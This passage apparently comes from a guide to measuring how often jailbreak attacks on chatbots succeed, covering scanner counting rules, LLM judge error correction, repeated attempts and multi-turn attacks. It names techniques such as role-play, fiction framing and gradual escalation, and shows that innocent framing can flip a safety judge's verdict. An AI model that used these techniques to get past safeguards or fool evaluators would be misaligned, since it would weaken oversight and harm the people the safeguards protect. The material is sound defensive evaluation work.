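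Unit 42 also found that every product was vulnerable "in some capacity". For each product and goal, it recorded whether any attempt had worked, and the one-message techniques alone amounted to 150 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one of the 150 would work 95% of the time. The finding is therefore compatible with a low success rate per attempt.

The counts are large enough to show that storytelling worked far better than the unrestricted persona on these products in late 2024. They are much less useful for judging a single product. The 25 attempts with one technique at one goal were five prompts sent five times each. If results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 25 attempts would provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

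The test is also of little use for estimating the retailer's largest risk, which is that its chatbot will reveal personal data. None of the consumer products did so in 200 attempts each, but they may not have had easy access to any personal data, whereas the retailer's chatbot searches a customer database.

### How definitions move the number

Commercial scanners have their own rules for counting. *Scans*, from Palo Alto Networks (Unit 42's parent), describes a scanner the company sells to businesses. The scanner can run a library of prepared attacks, use an LLM to invent attacks and adapt them to the chatbot's replies, or run the customer's own prompts.

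Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* gives two rules that affect the attack success rate (ASR) in scans with the prepared library. The scanner doesn't count attacks that return an error instead of a valid reply. It also sends each attack several times and counts it as one success if it works at least once.

Suppose the retailer's scanner sends 20 attack prompts five times each, and the log looks like this:

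| Attack prompts | Messages sent | Errors | Successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 that never worked | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 that worked once each | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 that worked twice | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 that worked four times | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 that always returned an error | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total: 20** | **100** | **20** | **8** |

The same log supports four different ASRs:

| | Errors left out | Errors counted as failed attacks |
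|---|---:|---:|
| Count every message | 8 of 80: 10% | 8 of 100: 8% |
| Count each prompt once | 4 of 16: 25% | 4 of 20: 20% |

Palo Alto Networks' rules give 25%. Garak counts every reply except, according to its reference manual, those it can't score, so it would give 10% if it left out the errors too. *Reading the report*, part of the manual for Strands Agents, a toolkit for AI agents, describes a third convention. The toolkit marks an attack as "passed" if the target resisted it or if it returned an error, although a separate field records the error. Anyone who counted only the passes would get a figure from the right-hand column.

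#### Messages or prompts

The 10% estimates the chance that one message works, given that it gets a reply, while the 25% is the share of prompts that work at least once in five tries, a kind of any-of-5 rate.

The second figure grows with the number of repeats, so a company comparing two such reports has to check that both scans used the same number.

#### What an error means

An error can be a fault, such as a timeout, or a guardrail blocking the message. Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for one company's models because its API rejected their prompts as too toxic. If a filter blocks a message by returning an error, the attack has failed, and leaving that attempt out of the count makes the chatbot look more vulnerable than it is.

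The effect can even make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose the retailer adds a filter that returns an error code for 8 of the 12 prompts that had never worked. The scanner now leaves out 12 prompts instead of 4, and the ASR rises from 25% to 50% although no attack has become easier. If the filter sent a polite refusal instead, the ASR would stay at 25%. The retailer should record the reason for every error, count blocked messages as failed attacks and resend any messages that timed out.

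#### Corrections and severity scores

Users of the Palo Alto Networks scanner can correct a verdict they think is wrong and have the software recalculate the ASR. The exported report records the original verdict, the correction, the user's identity and the time. But the table of attack details lists only prompts with at least one reply judged successful. Someone reviewing that table can find false alarms but not prompts where the judge missed every success, so the corrections will tend to lower the ASR. The CSV download includes every attempt, so the retailer could use it to check a sample of the supposed failures.

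The scanner also produces a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the number and severity of successful attacks. The company's experts rate severity subjectively, based on how sophisticated the technique is and how much damage it could do. They can't know what a leaked address would cost this retailer, so the score can't replace the harm estimates in a risk profile.

### How far to trust a low rate

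A scan has two advantages over other tests. It covers the configuration that customers will use, and a company can repeat it with the same attacks after changing a filter and compare the results prompt by prompt. Regular scans can also reveal changes that the company didn't make. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends repeated tests of closed models (those available only through the supplier's service) because their behaviour can drift.

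However, Derczynski and colleagues argue that a fixed set of prompts gets easier for the target to resist over time without the target becoming safer in general, because developers work on the known prompts. This had probably happened with the unrestricted persona in Unit 42's test.

Updating the scanner, however, makes scores harder to compare over time. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that scores aren't stable across versions, and that a newer version will most likely give the same target a worse overall score. If the retailer updates Garak between March and June, it can't tell whether a change in score came from the chatbot or the scanner. It could keep one set of prompts fixed to measure the effect of its own changes, and use a second, regularly updated set to estimate the current bypass rate.

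Coverage is uneven too. Garak's probes in 2024 included many ways of getting a model to ignore its instructions and several tests for toxic language, all in English. None tested for unauthorised refunds, so a retailer that ran every built-in probe would have no results for one of its main categories.

A Garak scan also can't rank the categories that do appear in it, because some probes use stronger attacks than others. According to Garak's *FAQ*, the results have no scientific validity, and scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. Derczynski and colleagues reject the use of Garak as a benchmark because they built it to discover weaknesses. Others still use it for measurement, including Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues, who base a risk score on it.

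Garak can account for a probe's difficulty. Garak's *Calibration* explains that the developers run each probe on a group of recent models and report how many standard deviations the target's pass rate lies from the group's average. If the target resists 90% of a probe's attacks but the other models typically resist 98%, the attacks are weak and the target is doing badly. A target can also score above the group's average and still fail often, because every model does. The models in the group don't have a company's guardrails around them, so a finished chatbot ought to beat the average.

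Attacks that adapt to the target are not always stronger than fixed ones. Garak includes a probe in which one language model tries to provoke toxic replies from another, adjusting its messages to the responses it gets. In an early test, 2.9% of GPT-4's replies contained toxic language, compared with 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, a weaker open model. The attacking model was a version of GPT-2, which is far less capable than GPT-4, so GPT-4's low rate could be due as much to the weak attacker as to its own resistance.

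The retailer can check whether its attacks are too weak by running them on a copy of its chatbot with the filters switched off, the protective rules removed from the system prompt and the search open to all the fictional customers' records. If 60 of 200 attacks extract an address from this copy and none do from the real configuration, the guardrails are stopping attacks that would otherwise work. If none of the 200 work on the copy either, the test provides no evidence that the guardrails protect customer data, and the retailer needs better attacks.

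## Experiments on the judges that score attacks

A scan's ASR depends on the judge as well as the chatbot. If the retailer's chatbot refuses an attack in unusual words, a detector that looks for standard refusals will count the attack as a success.

Two rates describe how accurate a judge is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

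### Changing the judge in Garak

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Some of these categories are techniques and others are kinds of harm. Two judges scored the same replies: Garak's default detectors, which mostly apply rules, and Grok-4.1, an LLM from xAI.

The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in each of 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories, so in some categories the choice of judge largely determined the ASR.

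To find out which judge was right, the team had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The default detectors matched this verifier 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time. The averages conceal large differences:

| Garak category | Default detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malicious software | 21% | 95% |
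| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |
| Leaked training data | 88% | 79% |

The detectors did better than Grok in four categories. One was leaked training data, presumably because comparing texts is a good way to spot a copied passage. The retailer's check for leaked customer data has the same advantage, because it compares replies with known records.

Replacing 17 of the detectors with Grok raised overall accuracy to 89.9%, and replacing the rest lowered it slightly. A majority vote of three LLM judges was no better than Grok alone.

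All these accuracy figures depend on the verifier, which agreed with a human annotator, the study's first author, on 93% of 200 replies (Wilson interval about 89% to 96%). The replies cover 25 categories, and about eight per category is too few to check the verifier in any one of them. The verifier and Grok are both LLMs with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. If they make the same mistakes, Grok's accuracy is lower than it appears.

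The study also gives an "interval" around each ASR, which is the ASR plus or minus the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. This bounds how much the ASR could change if one judge replaced the other. When two judges disagree on 20 of 100 replies, their counts of successful attacks can differ by as little as 0, if the disagreements split evenly, or as much as 20, if they all go the same way. So if one judge gives an ASR of 30%, the other's could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

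These ranges, which extend up to 33 points on either side, are not sampling intervals. They have no confidence level, and testing more attacks wouldn't reliably narrow them. They may also exclude the true rate, because both judges can be wrong about the same reply.

### Judges compared with people

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public set of tests. Three people had already labelled each reply, and their majority verdict was taken as the correct label. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this task. The other three were small, general-purpose LLMs from 2024.

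Gao gives each judge's TPR and its precision, the share of the replies it flags that are real successes. Those figures also determine its FPR and the ASR it would report:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR on the same replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People (majority of three) | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

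So a tester could have reported either 3% or 53% for the same replies. Gao didn't tune the LLM judges' instructions, so better instructions might have helped, and newer or larger models may do much better. But a company that uses a small model as its judge to save money could have this problem.

Harmless framing also affected the verdicts. Gao took harmful replies that a judge had correctly flagged and added innocent text around them, without changing the harmful content. Depending on the LLM judge, at least one of four framings reversed the verdict for 57% to 100% of the replies, although the 100% comes from only 16 replies. The classifier changed its verdict on 3%, but a more technical attack that used its internal workings reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people examined 80 of the altered replies and, after resolving five disagreements, found that all 80 were still harmful.

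This could matter even if nobody is trying to fool the judge. If the retailer tells its chatbot to add polite disclaimers to every reply, the measured ASR might fall without any change in how often attacks work.

#### When overall agreement is misleading

A judge can agree with a better one on most replies and still be useless for detecting compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had several LLMs sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasive answers, compliance and gibberish. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies but found no cases of compliance, while the reference judge found 128.

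The agreement was high because most replies were refusals, which are easy to recognise. Llama labelled 96 of the 128 compliant replies as evasive and the other 32 as refusals. The instructions counted answers that deflect into fiction or general education as evasive, and several attack techniques make a model give harmful answers in those styles.

Bin Safi recommends printing the number of replies under each label, which takes no extra work. A judge that labels 180 replies evasive and none compliant needs a manual check. The same advice applies to a judge with two labels, because a company told only "78% agreement" can't tell whether the judge ever detects a successful attack.

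### How judge errors change an ASR

Suppose the retailer makes 1,000 attempts in a category whose true bypass rate is 2%, and its judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The judge counts 18 of the 20 attacks that work, and wrongly counts 49 of the 980 that fail. The reported ASR is therefore 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the 67 counted successes are false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

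expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second is the failures that it labels as successes. When attacks rarely work, almost all the replies are failures, so even a small FPR has a large effect. If no attack worked, the success rate measured with this judge would still be about 5%.

With these error rates, the ASR is too high when the true rate is below one third. Above one third, it is too low because missed successes outnumber false alarms.

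Judge errors also make improvements look smaller. If the retailer changes a filter and halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the expected ASR falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%. Someone comparing the two reports could easily conclude that the new filter had almost no effect.

The formula can be rearranged to estimate the true rate. Collecting the terms gives ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate, so

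corrected rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the formula gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. Lee and colleagues trace the correction to a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, which have the same problem when a disease is rare. The correction works only if the TPR is well above the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about which attacks worked, and the formula divides by zero.

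Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. But precision depends on how many attacks really worked. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% on replies of which 45% were harmful. If only 2% of attacks had worked, the same TPR and FPR would produce a measured ASR of about 17.6% and a precision of about 11%. Multiplying that ASR by 83.5% would reduce it only to 14.7%.

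The correction that uses the TPR and FPR doesn't have this weakness, because those rates can stay the same when the share of successful attacks changes. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, it remained accurate when the share of successes differed between the labelled replies and the test, while three other methods became biased.

### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

The retailer doesn't know its judge's TPR and FPR, so people have to label some replies and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Suppose they label 100 failed attacks and the judge had counted five of them as successes. The estimated FPR is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which is 0.85, gives an error of about 2.6 points in the corrected rate. (The exact formula also multiplies by the share of attacks that failed, 0.98, which makes it 2.5.)

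That error is larger than the 2% the retailer is trying to measure. If the judge had flagged three of the 100 failures, the corrected rate would be 4.3%. If it had flagged eight, the formula would give −1.6%, which the retailer would have to report as zero.

Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with that of the test itself. If *n* is the number of attempts, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes, and *θ* (theta) is the corrected rate, the standard error is the square root of

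( ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)²

The three terms in the large bracket account for the limited number of attempts, the uncertain FPR and the uncertain TPR. With 1,000 attempts, 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, their individual errors are about 0.9, 2.5 and 0.07 points, and the combined standard error is 2.7 points.

To turn this into a 95% interval, the method first adds one right and one wrong verdict to each labelled group, and about two successes and two failures to the test counts, so that it works better with small samples. It then recalculates the corrected rate and the standard error, shifts the centre slightly, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%.

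For the retailer, the interval runs from 0% to about 6.5%. With 1,000 labelled failures, it would still run from 0% to 4.5%, because the number of attempts would then be the main source of uncertainty.

In simulations with a less accurate judge, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals not corrected for judge errors almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the errors canceled out.

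A corrected figure shouldn't replace the raw one in a risk profile, because the correction depends on error rates that may be wrong. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within agreed limits, reports the raw figure as its main result and the corrected one beside it to show how much judge errors could matter. It also uses software to identify violations that can be verified mechanically, and uses the judge only for the remaining cases. The retailer could likewise use software to detect leaked addresses, and use the LLM judge only for replies that reveal something indirectly.

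### How many replies people need to label

When bypasses are rare, the number of labelled failures matters most. This table assumes a TPR of 90% and counts only the error that comes from estimating the FPR:

| Judge's FPR | Error from 100 labelled failures | Labelled failures for an error of 1 point | Labelled failures for an error of 0.5 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3.8 points | 1,400 | 5,600 |
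| 5% | 2.6 points | 660 | 2,600 |
| 1% | 1.1 points | 125 | 500 |

Cutting the judge's false positive rate from 5% to 1% reduces the number of labels needed by about four fifths.

Labelled successes are less urgent. If the retailer's judge had a TPR of 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 2.3% instead of 2%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten successes and ten failures first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels. In this example, their rule means labelling roughly ten failures for every success. The retailer still needs enough successes to notice if its judge recognises none of them, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B. If the real chatbot produces too few, the copy with its guardrails switched off can supply more, although its replies may be easier to judge.

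#### When to leave the judge out

The retailer could instead ignore the judge and have people label a random sample of the attack replies. If they label 200 replies and find four successes, the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 5.0%. That is narrower than the 0% to 6.5% interval from combining the judge's 1,000 verdicts with 200 labels.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that correctly identifies 95% of successful attacks and 95% of failed ones gives a more precise estimate than human labelling only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. This holds even if the judge can score an unlimited number of replies. At 99% accuracy, the range widens to between 1% and 99%. Many of the rates that matter to the retailer are at or below the bottom of these ranges.

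Combining the two approaches often works better than using either alone. People can check every reply the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it doesn't. In the example, they would read the 67 flagged replies and find 18 real successes, so false alarms would no longer affect the count. If they also read 200 of the other 933 and found no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate among those 933 would be 1.5%, or about 14 more successes. The 1,000 attempts would therefore contain between 18 and about 32 successes, and people would have read 267 replies. Any claim about future attacks would still need the ordinary sampling interval.

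The retailer's test plan has 50 to 200 attempts in each cell, fewer than the 660 labelled failures that a judge with an FPR of 5% would need. It makes more sense for a person to read all 1,450 replies, which would take 24 hours. An LLM judge becomes more useful if the retailer repeats the scan every month, because the retailer can reuse the labels as long as the judge and the style of the replies stay the same.

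#### Disagreement between people

The correction treats human labels as the truth. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers independently labelled 40 replies. The reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two narrower judgments behind each verdict. One reviewer then labelled each of the remaining replies in a set of 859. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of people using six labels agreed on 85% of one small sample and 79% of another.

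Such disagreements matter most when successes are rare. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 2% will be measured as about 3%. The retailer should have two people label the same sample of replies, and clarify its success criterion if they disagree.

### Why each category needs its own error rates

Some categories are much harder to judge than others. Grok matched the verifier on every reply in one of Garak's categories, but on only 60% of replies about controversial topics. Estimating one TPR and FPR for the whole test would take less work, but it would miss these differences.

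Suppose the retailer's judge recognises 90% of successes in every category, but has an FPR of 1% for abusive language and 9% for unqualified legal advice, where the line between information and advice is unclear. The average FPR is 5%:

| | Abusive language | Legal advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| True bypass rate | 5% | 1% |
| Expected ASR | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| Corrected with the average FPR | 0.5% | 5.7% |
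| Corrected with the category's own FPR | 5% | 1% |

The raw figures rank the categories in the wrong order, and correcting them with the average FPR makes the error worse. A retailer that relied on the corrected figures would probably change the filter for legal advice and leave the more serious weakness unfixed.

Judges' error rates can also differ between attack techniques. In one set of Bin Safi's replies, two small judges missed all 26 successful attacks that used fictional framing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the subject. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their average accuracy would probably be higher in an ordinary scan, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the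 easy refusals.

A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as its underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scoring methods and used the same LLM for every method that needed a general-purpose one, but the methods still differed in how well they agreed with people. If the retailer rewrites its judge's instructions, the error rates measured with the old instructions no longer apply.

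Estimating the judge's error rates separately for all 16 cells of the retailer's grid would require thousands of labels. A reasonable compromise is to estimate them for each category, label a few replies from each technique, and split a category if the judge does noticeably worse on one technique. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports its judge's error rates separately for each kind of harm and each model.

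#### Comparing two configurations

If the judge's error rates are the same before and after a filter change, the comparison is much less uncertain. The corrected difference is the difference between the two ASRs divided by TPR − FPR, because the FPR subtracted from each ASR cancels out. In the earlier example, the ASR fell from 6.7% to 5.85%, and dividing that 0.85-point drop by 0.85 gives the true improvement of one point. If the retailer had wrongly estimated the FPR as 8%, it would still have calculated an improvement of 1.04 points.

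Changing a guardrail can change how the chatbot words its replies, and so change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues show that checking overall accuracy isn't enough to rule this out. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But the judge mostly misses successful attacks on one system and mostly raises false alarms on the other, so their expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. The retailer should label some replies from both configurations, especially if the new filter sends a message that is new to the judge.

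#### Several attempts at one goal

The correction applies to single replies. If a tester makes several attempts at each goal and counts the goal as met when any reply succeeds, each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. With an FPR of 5% and independent errors, the judge has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 failed attempts, so a chatbot that resisted every attack could still have an any-of-20 rate of 64%. For each goal that the judge counts as met, people should therefore check the flagged replies until they find a real success or have checked them all.

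## Tests with repeated attempts and long conversations

The retailer's threat model allows each attacker 20 messages, so an attacker whose first message fails can send another. A test that makes only one attempt at each goal doesn't measure what this attacker could achieve.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. As in the calculation for tests with no successes, *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

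any-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The earlier figure of 98% for 392 attempts at *p* = 1% comes from this formula. Even very small one-shot rates grow large if the attacker can keep going:

| One-shot rate | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | almost 100% |

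If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs roughly 0.7/*p* attempts for an even chance of at least one success and 3/*p* for a 95% chance. When *p* is 2%, that means about 35 and 150 attempts.

### Why the average rate is not enough

The formula needs the success rate for one particular goal, but a test usually gives an average over many goals. Three chatbots with the same average can respond very differently to persistence:

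| How success varies between goals | One-shot rate | Any-of-50 rate | Any-of-1,000 rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every goal has a 2% chance per attempt | 2% | 64% | almost 100% |
| One goal in five has a 10% chance, the rest none | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| One goal in 50 always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Persistence defeats the first chatbot. It gains nothing against the third, although anyone who picks the right goal there succeeds at once.

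Putting the average into the formula gives the highest any-of-K rate compatible with that average. The curve flattens as *p* rises, so goals with above-average rates add less to the result than goals with below-average rates take away. This maximum holds only if the chance of success stays the same across attempts, and an attacker who learns from refusals can exceed it.

A test with one attempt per goal can't tell these chatbots apart, so the retailer has to make several attempts at each goal and record each goal's results separately. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) sent each of 384 attacks 50 times to a simulated application. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks, played the target and judged the replies. Most attacks almost never worked, but some worked fairly often. An attacker with a fixed number of messages therefore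 has to choose between trying new wordings and repeating promising ones.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as met only if all *K* attempts succeed, the opposite of the any-of-*K* measure. With 50 attempts, this all-of-*K* rate is practically zero for the first chatbot above and 2% for the third. It is the relevant rate when an attacker wants a dependable method, perhaps to sell, while the any-of-*K* rate is relevant when one success is enough, such as obtaining a single customer's address.

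The retailer doesn't need a new test for each value of *K*. If it makes 20 attempts at a goal and one works, five attempts picked at random from the 20 would include the successful one a quarter of the time. In general, with *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated any-of-K rate for that goal is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

for any *K* up to *n*. Averaging over the goals gives a curve that shows how quickly persistence pays off.

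The sample size for an any-of-K rate is the number of goals. If the retailer makes 20 attempts at each of 40 goals and succeeds at least once on six of them, the any-of-20 rate is 15%, with a Wilson interval from 7% to 29% based on the 40 goals, not the 800 attempts.

### Asking the same thing again

The simplest persistent attacker resends a plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sending 100 harmful requests, unchanged, to the old Llama 2 chat models. They collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 combinations of temperature and similar settings, then also tested some higher temperatures.

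On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with the temperature. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance to others that had practically never worked. These effects roughly canceled out in the one-shot average but not over 49 attempts, because a request with even a small chance per attempt is much more likely to succeed at least once than a request with almost none. On the 7-billion-parameter model, both rates rose with the temperature.

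In another experiment, they sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison to the smaller model at a temperature of 2.0. Simply repeating each prompt up to 50 times met 83% of the goals. The best of the 17 attack methods in that comparison had scored 88% on this model with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Many of the prompts were also harmless, and few companies would run a chatbot at that temperature.

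These rates don't apply to current models, but the experiments show how to test an attack technique. If the retailer makes 20 attempts at each goal with role-play, it should also make 20 with a plain request. Otherwise it can't tell whether the role-play helped or the attacker just had more chances.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated requests at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They asked Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model 50 harmful questions. With one attempt each, none succeeded according to any of three judges. With 100 attempts each, the judges gave these any-of-100 rates:

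| Judge | Goals met |
|---|---:|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| LLM with written scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The phrase search counts any reply that doesn't contain a listed refusal phrase, and some of those replies were incoherent. It found at least one such reply among the 100 for every question. The human figure is only a rough estimate, but by that estimate a model that had refused all 50 questions answered about two fifths of them when asked repeatedly. A one-shot rate of just over 0.5% for every question would produce that result, and at that rate, asking each of the 50 questions once would get no answers about three times in four.

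The number of attempts can also change which technique looks most dangerous. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna, another old model, wrapping requests in fiction achieved 32% of the attack goals with one reply per goal, while repeatedly rewriting the request achieved 64% with up to 25. When they limited both techniques to five replies per goal, fiction achieved 66% and rewriting 16%. For that comparison they also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

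### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Few companies can run 1,000 attempts at every goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict the result from fewer attempts.

They assume that success rates vary between goals according to a beta distribution, the same family of curves that partial pooling uses for categories. From the number of successes at each goal, they estimate the distribution's shape, including a parameter *α* (alpha) that describes how the rates are spread near zero. If the tester has measured the rate for *n* attempts, the prediction for a larger number *N* is

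any-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Suppose 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3. Then (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, so ten times as many attempts would halve the share of goals that hold out, from 40% to 20%. A smaller *α* means slower growth. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, which contradicts their own formula.)

The test covered 159 harmful requests, three attack techniques, two models and two judges. Predictions of the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which calculates each request's success rate separately and puts it into the any-of-K formula, was wrong by 12 points. It assigns a rate of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, although some of these requests would succeed within 1,000.

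The ranking of techniques changed here too. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters worked less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had a higher success rate by the 15th.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need, accurately enough for a company to tell whether an attack would take an afternoon or a month. In three cases, meeting 95% of the goals took 484, 320 and 223 attempts, and the predictions based on 200 attempts were about 466, 382 and 197.

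However, a beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. This is wrong for impossible goals, such as extracting another customer's address when the retailer's search can't reach other customers' records. The retailer should use the method only where the model or a filter is the defence, and it has to estimate *α* again if the goals, technique, chatbot or judge change.

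### Conversations that build on earlier replies

An attacker can send 20 messages in 20 separate conversations or in one long one. The any-of-K formula describes only separate conversations. In a long conversation, the attacker reads each reply before choosing the next message, so the chance of success changes from one message to the next.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) lists the choices involved in a multi-turn attack, such as how to use earlier replies, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop. Published methods usually bundle these choices, so a method with a higher attack success rate than another may have better prompts, or it may just allow more turns.

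#### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells chatbot filters. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts and also ran 1,456 conversations across all the models, containing 6,986 attacks. The table gives the ASRs for seven of the models:

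| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning did about equally badly on single prompts, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all 15 models and Grok without reasoning had the highest. A company that compared only their single-prompt results would have had no reason to prefer either. Turning on Grok's reasoning setting, which makes the model work through a problem before it replies, halved its ASR in conversations, so a company should test the exact settings it intends to use.

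The two tests used different attacks, so the gap between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts because they had high success rates, and all three Amazon models did better in conversations than on those prompts. To measure the effect of conversation alone, a tester would have to pursue the same goals in both tests.

The second column also counts attacks rather than conversations, and a conversation contained almost five attacks on average. For GPT-5.4, the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be about a quarter if the successes were concentrated in a few conversations, or about three quarters if they were spread independently. Attacks in the same conversation are probably related, so the intervals should be wider than those from Cisco's formula, which assumes independent attempts.

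Conversations also produced a different list of weak categories:

| | Highest ASRs across the 15 models |
|---|---|
| Single prompts | Hate speech (28%), profanity (26%), specialised advice (23%) |
| Conversations | Murder (61%), human exploitation (56%), forest exploitation (51%) |

The two tests used different harm categories, so their results don't show how much the success rate changed in any one category. Each conversation figure comes from 75 attacks, or about five per model, so one success changes a model's rate by about 20 percentage points. The ASR for prompt extraction was 41%, with a Wilson interval from 31% to 53% even if the attacks were independent. This result is a good reason for a company to test for prompt extraction, but it isn't an estimate of the rate for any particular chatbot.

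*MultiBreak* (2026), an academic benchmark, gives some evidence that conversations expose different weaknesses than single prompts do. In the categories where single prompts worked least often, six-turn conversations had higher ASRs. The single prompts all came from one automated method, so its limits could explain part of the difference.

ASR varied much more between models than between conversation strategies. In Cisco's tests, the average ASR across all 15 models ranged only from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the best and worst models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

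Cisco tested the models without a company's system prompt or filters, so none of these rates is a bypass rate for a finished chatbot. The retailer needs its own conversation tests, especially if its filters check one message at a time. Such a filter may miss a request that an attacker spreads over six harmless-looking messages.

### From a test to a whole deployment

So far, *K* has been the number of attempts at one goal. A company may also want to know whether anything will go wrong in a year of user messages. Most of this risk can come from a few unusual messages, which a small test will probably not include.

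Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the risk from those messages by looking at the most dangerous ones in the test. The method has five steps:

1. Collect test messages of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate each message's probability *p* of getting a bad reply, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of one specific bad reply from the model's own token probabilities.
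3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of messages expected in deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

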